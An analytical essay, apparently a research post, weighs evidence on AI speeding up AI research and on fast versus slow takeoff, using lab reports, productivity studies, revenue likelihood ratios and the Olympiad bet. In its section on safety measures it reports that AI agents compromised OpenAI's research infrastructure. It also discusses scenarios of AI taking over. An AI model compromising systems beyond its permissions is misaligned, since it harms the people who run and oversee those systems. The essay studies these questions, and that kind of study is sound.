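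Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. That is weak evidence of faster research, because the models balance speed and depth differently, and a company can launch several such versions close together without improving its best model each time. Argon was the first of the four, so Kavukcuoglu was partly describing the same work in which Google had found no significant acceleration.

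Both statements could be true. People use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, and Ord, in his essay for Forethought, applies it even to cases where humans still do almost all the work. Also, if new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more effort to keep improving at the same rate, and AI could supply much of it. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though the trend stayed straight, which would not be a speed-up by Christiano's standard.

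The settings may have mattered too. Google made its finding in a safety assessment, where a large speed-up would have counted as a risk, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a successful run of products to a newspaper. The October finding deserves more weight because Google compared capability with an earlier trend.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI is more confident that its research is speeding up. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its research staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000.

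How much this speeds up research depends on how much an agent's day of work contributes compared with a person's. As in the earlier worked example, assume that twice the labour makes progress 1.4 times as fast. If an agent does as much in a day as a person, total labour is 4.1 times what the staff could do alone, and research goes about twice as fast, which would already be Christiano's first doubling. If an agent does a tenth as much, research goes only 14% faster. Both figures assume that there are enough chips for the extra experiments.

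OpenAI's other findings suggest a value well below a full human day. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity, though it thinks the tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

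Some of its evidence doesn't depend on people's impressions. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents have evidently removed a source of delay, though nobody knows how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

In November, a second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covered agent use, researchers' time, lines of code, experiments and a capability index. Of these, only the index measures how good the resulting models are. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, gives some of the results:

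- Agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help.
- They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs.
- They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

OpenAI still called people central to AI development. Christiano expected roughly this unevenness from gradual automation, although Yudkowsky never said that AI would become useful at every research task at the same time.

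Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, they said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. A year earlier, they had put the gain at less than half that. The rise fits a gradual speed-up, but people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

### Tests with a comparison group

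Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

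METR tried again with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited programmers took about 4% less. METR warned that these figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As AI gets more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, and the cleanest method of measuring its effect stops working.

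Neither study measures AI research as a whole. An experiment by Epoch AI comes closer by testing whether AI can invent something that improves AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave agents a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, which had never seen the researchers' paper, ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from the researchers' technique.

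This is only one technique, and agents might do better on others. But it tests a part of research that the figures on code and running time don't measure. A lab's agents could do most of the programming while people still came up with nearly all the important ideas.

### Why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure

AI wrote 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by the time The Decoder published *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Most people would guess from these numbers that Google's software work had sped up enormously.

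AI research may have sped up, but AI's 75% share of the code written at Google doesn't show whether it has. If Google's programmers still write as much code themselves as before, that share means the total has quadrupled. If they write a quarter as much and AI writes the rest, the total hasn't changed. The share also covers all of Google, most of whose software has nothing to do with AI research.

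Even a real gain in programming speed produces a smaller gain in research speed, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole job takes 73% as long, so the researcher gets through it 1.36 times as fast. Instant programming would raise this only to 1.67 times.

The time saved may also just lengthen the backlog at another stage of research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists in many fields, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to check AI's output. In AI research, the backlog would mostly be experiments waiting for chips.

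### Separating a speed-up from higher spending

Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so OpenAI can't tell how many of those experiments are due to AI agents.

With the weights Ho and Whitfill give computing and labour in their estimates for OpenAI, doubling a lab's research computing raises its total research input by 59%, while doubling its labour raises it by only 26%. Agents that did as much work as the entire human staff would therefore add about as much as three months of growth in research computing at OpenAI's 2022–2025 rate. Growth in computing can hide a large contribution from AI, and it can also produce an acceleration that people mistake for self-improvement.

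AI progress has probably already sped up once for reasons other than AI automating research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) found that the best models' scores on its general index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. At that time AI still wrote a small minority of Google's code, and agents that could do hours of research work didn't exist. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, and with much heavier spending on that kind of training. If the same change had come in 2026, many people would have taken it for the start of recursive self-improvement.

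The more recent measures don't show a second change of that size. Google's internal index rose steadily until Argon, and Naam found no speed-up across all labs when Mythos Preview came out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. That is very fast, but a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth, and Christiano's forecast requires doubling times to get shorter.

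Safety measures distort the trend in the other direction. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model further, and computing for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop but were presumably not their first choice. If agents were speeding up research at the same time, a capability index would show only the net effect.

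### The November forecasts of Patel and Erdil

With so little direct measurement, forecasters rely on indirect evidence. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

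The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious two weeks later in a debate that Patel published, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, about ten years after Patel expects AI to match experts everywhere.

Patel and Erdil are forecasting slightly different things, and Patel's 2030 falls after Erdil's 2029 cut-off, so both could be right about the next two years. They mostly disagree about how quickly success in one field carries over to others. Checking a proof takes a computer little time or processing power, whereas testing an idea about how to train AI takes more of both, and the agents in Epoch's experiment did poorly at finding such an idea. But AI went from struggling with research mathematics to solving famous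 problems in about a year, so a score of 15% might soon rise.

Patel expects AI to match human AI researchers close to March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Both dates are compatible with either gradual or sudden progress. Patel's forecast could come true if research speeds up steadily for two years, or if very little changes until a model in 2028 can suddenly work alone.

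### Telling a gradual speed-up from a threshold

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop about automating AI research. Some observers took the labs' growing use of AI as a sign that full automation and a rapid acceleration were coming. Others considered it a mundane extension of existing software tools. More data on how much the labs use AI won't resolve this disagreement, because both groups expect usage to rise.

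The present figures count against a future in which AI is hardly used for AI research until the decisive system appears. Yudkowsky said that such a future wouldn't surprise him, but labs in 2026 already use AI in their research. They adopted the tools as soon as the tools worked, and checking, debugging and routine programming were the first tasks the tools took over. Christiano deserves some credit for predicting this, but not yet for predicting the speed-up itself, since the one lab that compared its progress with a trend found nothing significant.

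A small speed-up would be very hard to detect. If research went 20% faster for a year, the best models would be about two and a half months ahead of the old trend. Epoch's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity was uncertain by more than that in both directions. If research went twice as fast for a year, models would be a year ahead, which people should notice if they could rule out extra chips as the cause.

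The share of work that needs a person may be more revealing than the capability trend. Christiano expects people to be contributing only modestly by the time AI replaces them. If people instead remain essential to a few steps, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, research could stay near its old speed until AI learns those steps, then accelerate sharply. Google's 88% is consistent with both cases, because it counts the changes that involved a person without measuring how much the person did. A better figure for labs to publish would be hours of human work per successful experiment, at a fixed amount of computing.

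Even good figures would be useful only if they were published often enough to track the change. OpenAI's two reports appeared ten weeks apart. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month or less. If so, the whole change could happen between reports.

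## How much the boom should change anyone's mind

The labs' figures on their own research don't yet show which kind of takeoff is coming, so the boom is still some of the best evidence available. One way to measure its strength is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, someone who thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and then sees something three times as probable under slow takeoff, should move to odds of three to one in favor of slow takeoff, or a 75% chance.

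### Christiano's calculation

Christiano estimated such a ratio in 2023, when he guessed that large AI models were earning about $1 billion a year. He assumed that if takeoff is fast, the jump could come at any level of annual AI revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. If takeoff is slow, revenue passes through all six steps before growth becomes explosive.

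Revenue of $1 billion is two steps up. On slow takeoff, AI was certain to get that far without a jump. On fast takeoff, there was a one in three chance that the jump would already have happened, so the chance of getting that far was only two thirds. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ ⅔, or 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff. At $100 billion, four of the six steps have passed and the ratio is 3. For any level of revenue, the formula is

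likelihood ratio = log(top of range ÷ bottom of range) ÷ log(top of range ÷ present revenue).

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion gives a ratio of 3.2. Adding other companies' AI products would change this very little because the scale is logarithmic. Doubling the revenue would raise the ratio only to 3.8.

Anyone who already took AI revenue into account in 2023 should not apply the full factor of 3.2 now. They have already applied a factor of 1.5, which leaves about 2.1 for everything since. Each tenfold increase in revenue also counts for more than the last. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion multiplies the ratio by 1.5, going from there to $1 trillion doubles it, and reaching $10 trillion without a jump would rule out this version of fast takeoff.

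The calculation compares only two hypotheses. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that the absence of a jump so far also favours people who think AI will never reach human level. Christiano answered that he was measuring progress towards takeoff by revenue, not by date. Growing revenue is evidence that weak AI has a large effect on the world, which he had expected and Yudkowsky had not. This favours Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, but someone who expects AI to become a large, ordinary industry and then stop improving would have predicted the same revenue.

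### How much the range matters

The result depends heavily on the range Christiano chose. The table shows the ratio under other choices.

| Where fast takeoff puts the jump | Ratio at $100 billion | Ratio at $131 billion | Ratio at $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million to $1 trillion | 5 | 5.7 | Ruled out |
| $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano's range) | 3 | 3.2 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
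| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Only above $1 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Christiano was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, which lowers the ratio at $100 billion from 3 to about 2.3. Raising only the bottom, to $1 billion, lowers it from 3 to 2. Byrnes would support raising the bottom, because he thought it had always been obvious that weak AI could earn at least $1 billion.

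For someone who always expected the jump to come once AI revenue was above $1 trillion, revenue so far is no evidence for or against that view. The position is consistent, but it is much more convincing from someone who already held it when revenue was $1 billion.

The first row applies to people who thought AI would never become a very large industry before takeoff, and they should now shift by a factor of more than five. Yudkowsky came close to this view in 2021, when he found Christiano's forecast of trillions in investment and revenue nearly impossible, although he never gave a ceiling. A ratio of 2 or 3 is reasonable for most other people, since few of them had a definite range in mind beforehand.

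### Why confident people barely move

The same ratio changes people's minds by very different amounts, depending on what they believed before. The table shows the chance of fast takeoff after weaker or stronger evidence for slow takeoff.

| Chance of fast takeoff before | After a factor of 2 | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% |
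| 90% | 82% | 75% | 64% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |

A factor of 3 is enough to make an undecided person clearly expect slow takeoff, but it lowers the confidence of someone who was 99% sure of fast takeoff only to 97%, a change too small for anyone listening to them to notice.

Another participant made this point to Christiano in 2023, after he complained that Yudkowsky and others weren't acknowledging the evidence. Christiano had said that the growth of AI revenue and investment was evidence worth more than a factor of four, which is about two bits, since each bit is a factor of two. The participant thought Yudkowsky could accept all of that evidence and still have fast takeoff as his main hypothesis. In the participant's view, Christiano might fairly call Yudkowsky's starting position overconfident, but he couldn't accuse him of failing to update from it.

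Christiano's factor of four concerns whether scaling up deep learning will soon transform the world, a slightly different question from how fast takeoff will be. He thought rapid growth was almost certain if deep learning was going to have that effect, and perhaps 25% likely otherwise. The figure can't simply be carried over to takeoff speed, because someone can believe deep learning will be transformative and still expect a very rapid takeoff, as Aschenbrenner does.

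Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people usually get when they compare realistic views of a messy subject. Ten such factors would bring someone who was 99.9% sure down to even odds, so he thought nobody could keep dismissing one or two every few years. He accepted that people could still find fast takeoff more plausible, but objected that they hadn't stated their view in a way that let anyone learn from events, and he couldn't tell what evidence would shift it.

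He is right that small updates accumulate, but they should be multiplied in full only when each one rests on new evidence. Revenue, investment and the number of people working on AI have all risen together, and each partly caused the others. If someone multiplies a factor of 3 for revenue by a factor of 2 for investment and concludes that the odds of slow takeoff over fast takeoff have risen sixfold, they have counted some of the same evidence twice.

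### Investment is weaker evidence than revenue

In mid-2025, the commenter who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the investment boom alone favoured slower takeoff by about 2:1. The commenter reasoned that gradual views of takeoff had predicted massive investment, while the view that a small team would suddenly build superintelligence had predicted almost nothing about it. The commenter agreed that this evidence would make little difference to a very confident person.

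A lower ratio for investment makes sense. Customers pay for AI because it is useful to them now, so revenue measures how much weak AI can do. A company building a data centre is betting on what customers will want in a few years, and it may be wrong. It may also be spending because it expects a jump. An investor persuaded by *Situational Awareness* would want to own as many chips as possible before AI took over AI research. Revenue also reflects investors' expectations, though to a lesser degree, because some customers are start-ups spending their investors' money.

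The four largest technology companies will have about $730 billion in capital spending in 2026. Using that figure in place of revenue in Christiano's formula raises the ratio from 3.2 to 5.3. That result is too high, because most of the money comes from advertising, shopping, ordinary cloud services and outside investors.

The boom is also much stronger evidence against some kinds of fast takeoff than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a boom this large was 90% if takeoff will be slow, 70% if the jump will happen inside a rich lab, and 20% if a small team will produce it. The boom would then favour slow takeoff over the rich-lab version by a factor of only 1.3, but over the small-team version by a factor of 4.5. Someone who had considered the two kinds of fast takeoff equally likely would get an overall ratio of 2, the same as the commenter's estimate. Their probability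 that a fast takeoff would happen in a rich lab would rise from 50% to 78%.

If the numbers are close to these, the boom should change which kind of fast takeoff a person expects more than whether they expect one. Fast-takeoff writers have changed their views in roughly this way, and most of their newer scenarios are set in large companies. Byrnes is an exception and has more to explain than the others.

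### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Some evidence since 2021 favours the other side. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold in at least one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

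Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without entering. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true when a betting market on the question paid out.

In 2022 he wrote that a gold medal would be significant evidence that social obstacles and engineering effort, rather than slow, smooth improvement in machine learning, would limit takeoff. He said he might move from a 30% chance of hard takeoff to 50%. In odds, that is a shift from 3:7 to 1:1, or a factor of 2.3 in favour of fast takeoff, not much smaller than the factor of 3.2 that present AI revenue gives for slow takeoff.

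But he also said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That happened in 2025, when the winning systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the medal revealed little new ability, because the five were within reach of systems that already existed. Two months earlier, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad. Failing on the "brutal" sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

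Christiano had foreseen that luck would matter. With four contests, it was fairly likely that one would have a set of problems that was easy for a machine, and he thought this accounted for most of the chance of gold. The gold came sooner than he expected, but it followed visible progress rather than a sharp jump, since AI had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024.

People also didn't need to believe in fast takeoff to predict it. One commenter on the bet thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance even higher than Yudkowsky did. Christiano offered Yudkowsky one bit of credit for winning, meaning that someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If Christiano had won, he would have claimed only an eighth of a bit. But he added in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither of them had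 thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable for people to barely change their views.

Christiano's own numbers show how the evidence on the two sides combines. The full Olympiad update takes him from 30% to 50%, and present AI revenue then brings him down to 24%. If the medal had moved him only to 40%, he would end up at 17%. With the wider revenue range he was willing to allow, the full Olympiad update would leave him at 29%, close to where he began.

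His 30% was for fast takeoff measured by the output-doubling test. He gave only about 10–20% to what he called the crazier world that Yudkowsky imagined. Applying the same revenue ratio of 3.2 would reduce that to about 3–7%, before any adjustment for the Olympiad.

### Capability ahead of economic effect

The Olympiad medal was an early example of a wider pattern. By 2026, anybody could rent an AI that programmed very well, and AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but its effect on the economy was still hard to see. In a forum post that year, one writer argued that people in 2021 would have been surprised by how little effect such systems had. The writer counted this in Yudkowsky's favor, since it now seemed more plausible that things would look normal to most people "until they very suddenly don't".

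A commenter replied that AI revenue of about 0.4% of American output wasn't small and was growing very fast. The writer agreed, but had meant that it was small for AI this capable. If people had been told in 2021 about the gold medal and how widely available the models would be, they would have expected to know by now whether output would double over four years before it first doubled within one.

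The absence of faster growth is only weak evidence by itself, because Christiano never expected it by 2026. While discussing the Olympiad bet, he offered to bet on four consecutive years of growth above 10% caused by automation, and he put the chance of that happening before 2045 at 25%. But he presumably wouldn't have predicted that growth would still be ordinary more than a year after an AI won Olympiad gold, a result he had given less than an 8% chance.

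How much this supports fast takeoff depends on why AI's economic effects have lagged. If AI could already do a large share of office work and companies are just slow to adopt it, then capability is far ahead of the economy, and the strongest systems may well arrive before the economy catches up. But AI may also be worse at most jobs than its results in mathematics suggest, since most paid work is much harder to check than a proof. In that case, economic effects are small because AI's abilities are uneven, and less capability is going unused.

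AI could become useful quite suddenly even if its reliability rises smoothly. One participant in the 2025 discussion of Byrnes's essay described how this might happen in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. As long as a person has to check everything the AI does, the job can't cost less than the checking. If checking takes 30% as long as doing the job by hand, AI can make the worker at most a little over three times as productive. Once the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, the remaining cost falls almost to zero.

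Small economic effects don't necessarily point to a sharp jump in capability, however. In the discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay about why AI might do little for growth, one reader argued that small effects are evidence only against a slow takeoff with large economic consequences, and should make people expect a slow takeoff without large consequences instead. AI could improve steadily for years while regulation and old habits kept it out of most industries.

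Christiano's output-doubling test would still count that as a fast takeoff if output then doubled within one year. Weak economic effects therefore make a fast takeoff by his test more likely, without making a sudden leap in AI capabilities much more likely. Revenue and output are also imperfect guides to power. Kokotajlo points out that European states controlled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, well before world output began to grow noticeably faster.

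### What early dates imply

The date when very powerful AI arrives may matter more to this argument than the amount of money spent so far. Suppose world output starts its first one-year doubling in January 2031. To pass Christiano's test for slow takeoff, output would have to complete a four-year doubling by then. That doubling would have to start by January 2027, which is next month, and growth would have to average 19% a year over those four years, which hardly anyone expects. A person who thinks AI will transform the economy that abruptly by 2031 is therefore almost committed to fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, however large the boom has been.

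Some years ago, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano had said in conversation that takeoff would probably be fast if human-level AI came within ten years, though Kokotajlo invited Christiano to correct him. The economy at the time showed no sign of the growth that a slow takeoff within ten years would need. Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded that powerful AI was further away, while Kokotajlo mostly concluded that takeoff would not be slow.

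Kokotajlo's conclusion has become easier to defend as forecasters have moved their dates earlier. If Patel is right that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, weaker AI has very little time to transform the economy first. If Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, a four-year doubling of the economy could start as late as the mid-2030s and still finish before then.

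### Scoring the two forecasters in 2026

The commenter who defended AI's economic impact in 2026 also compared Christiano's and Yudkowsky's expectations with actual AI revenue. Christiano seemed to have expected more than $10 trillion a year before AI could easily take over the world. The commenter thought more than $10 trillion was unlikely but $10 trillion was plausible, and expected revenue to pass $1 trillion. Yudkowsky's view, as the commenter understood it, implied far less. The commenter judged that events were turning out closer to Christiano's view on a log scale.

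This verdict depends on the figure assigned to Yudkowsky, who never gave one for total AI revenue. If it is $1 billion, the midpoint between him and Christiano on a log scale is $100 billion, which revenue has already passed. If it is $100 billion, the size he allowed in 2021 for an industry of AI companions, the midpoint is $1 trillion, and revenue is still closer to his figure. On a linear scale, either figure would be closer than Christiano's until revenue reached about $5 trillion.

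A log scale is fair for judging forecasts of something that has grown more than a hundredfold in about three years, but it is less suitable for judging whether the world has been transformed. A trillion dollars is less than 1% of world output, and an amount that size could leave most people's lives much the same.

The commenter's verdict is also partly a forecast, since it concerns revenue at the time AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. At times in 2026, it seemed that forecast might come true very quickly. Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a pace that would multiply revenue about eightyfold in a year. When OpenAI and Anthropic each had a run rate of around $30 billion, the investor Elad Gil (2026) wrote in *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier* that many people thought both could reach $100 billion by the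 end of the year. OpenAI has reached about $50 billion and Anthropic about $81 billion. Their combined run rate has risen by about 31% since July, which is closer to doubling in a year than to growing tenfold.

If total revenue keeps doubling every year, it will be about $2 trillion at the end of 2030. If it triples every year, it will be nearly $11 trillion, about what Christiano expected. For his original figure to hold, slow-takeoff writers therefore need revenue to grow very fast or powerful AI to arrive later.

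The scenario *AI 2027* has had the opposite problem. One of its authors wrote in a discussion at Second Thoughts that AI revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast, while AI progress was 17% slower than forecast, judging by estimates for February 2026. So even people who expected a rapid takeoff in a rich industry underestimated the revenue from weaker AI and overestimated how fast AI would improve. The difference is small, but in the direction Christiano would have predicted.

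Christiano made his revenue calculation in 2023, when by his guess AI earned less than a hundredth of what it does now. He conceded the Olympiad prediction in 2025. The commenter who scored him in 2026 believed he had moved away from expecting $10 trillion before AI could take over. That would bring his view of the economy closer to Yudkowsky's, even as revenue moved closer to Christiano's own forecast.
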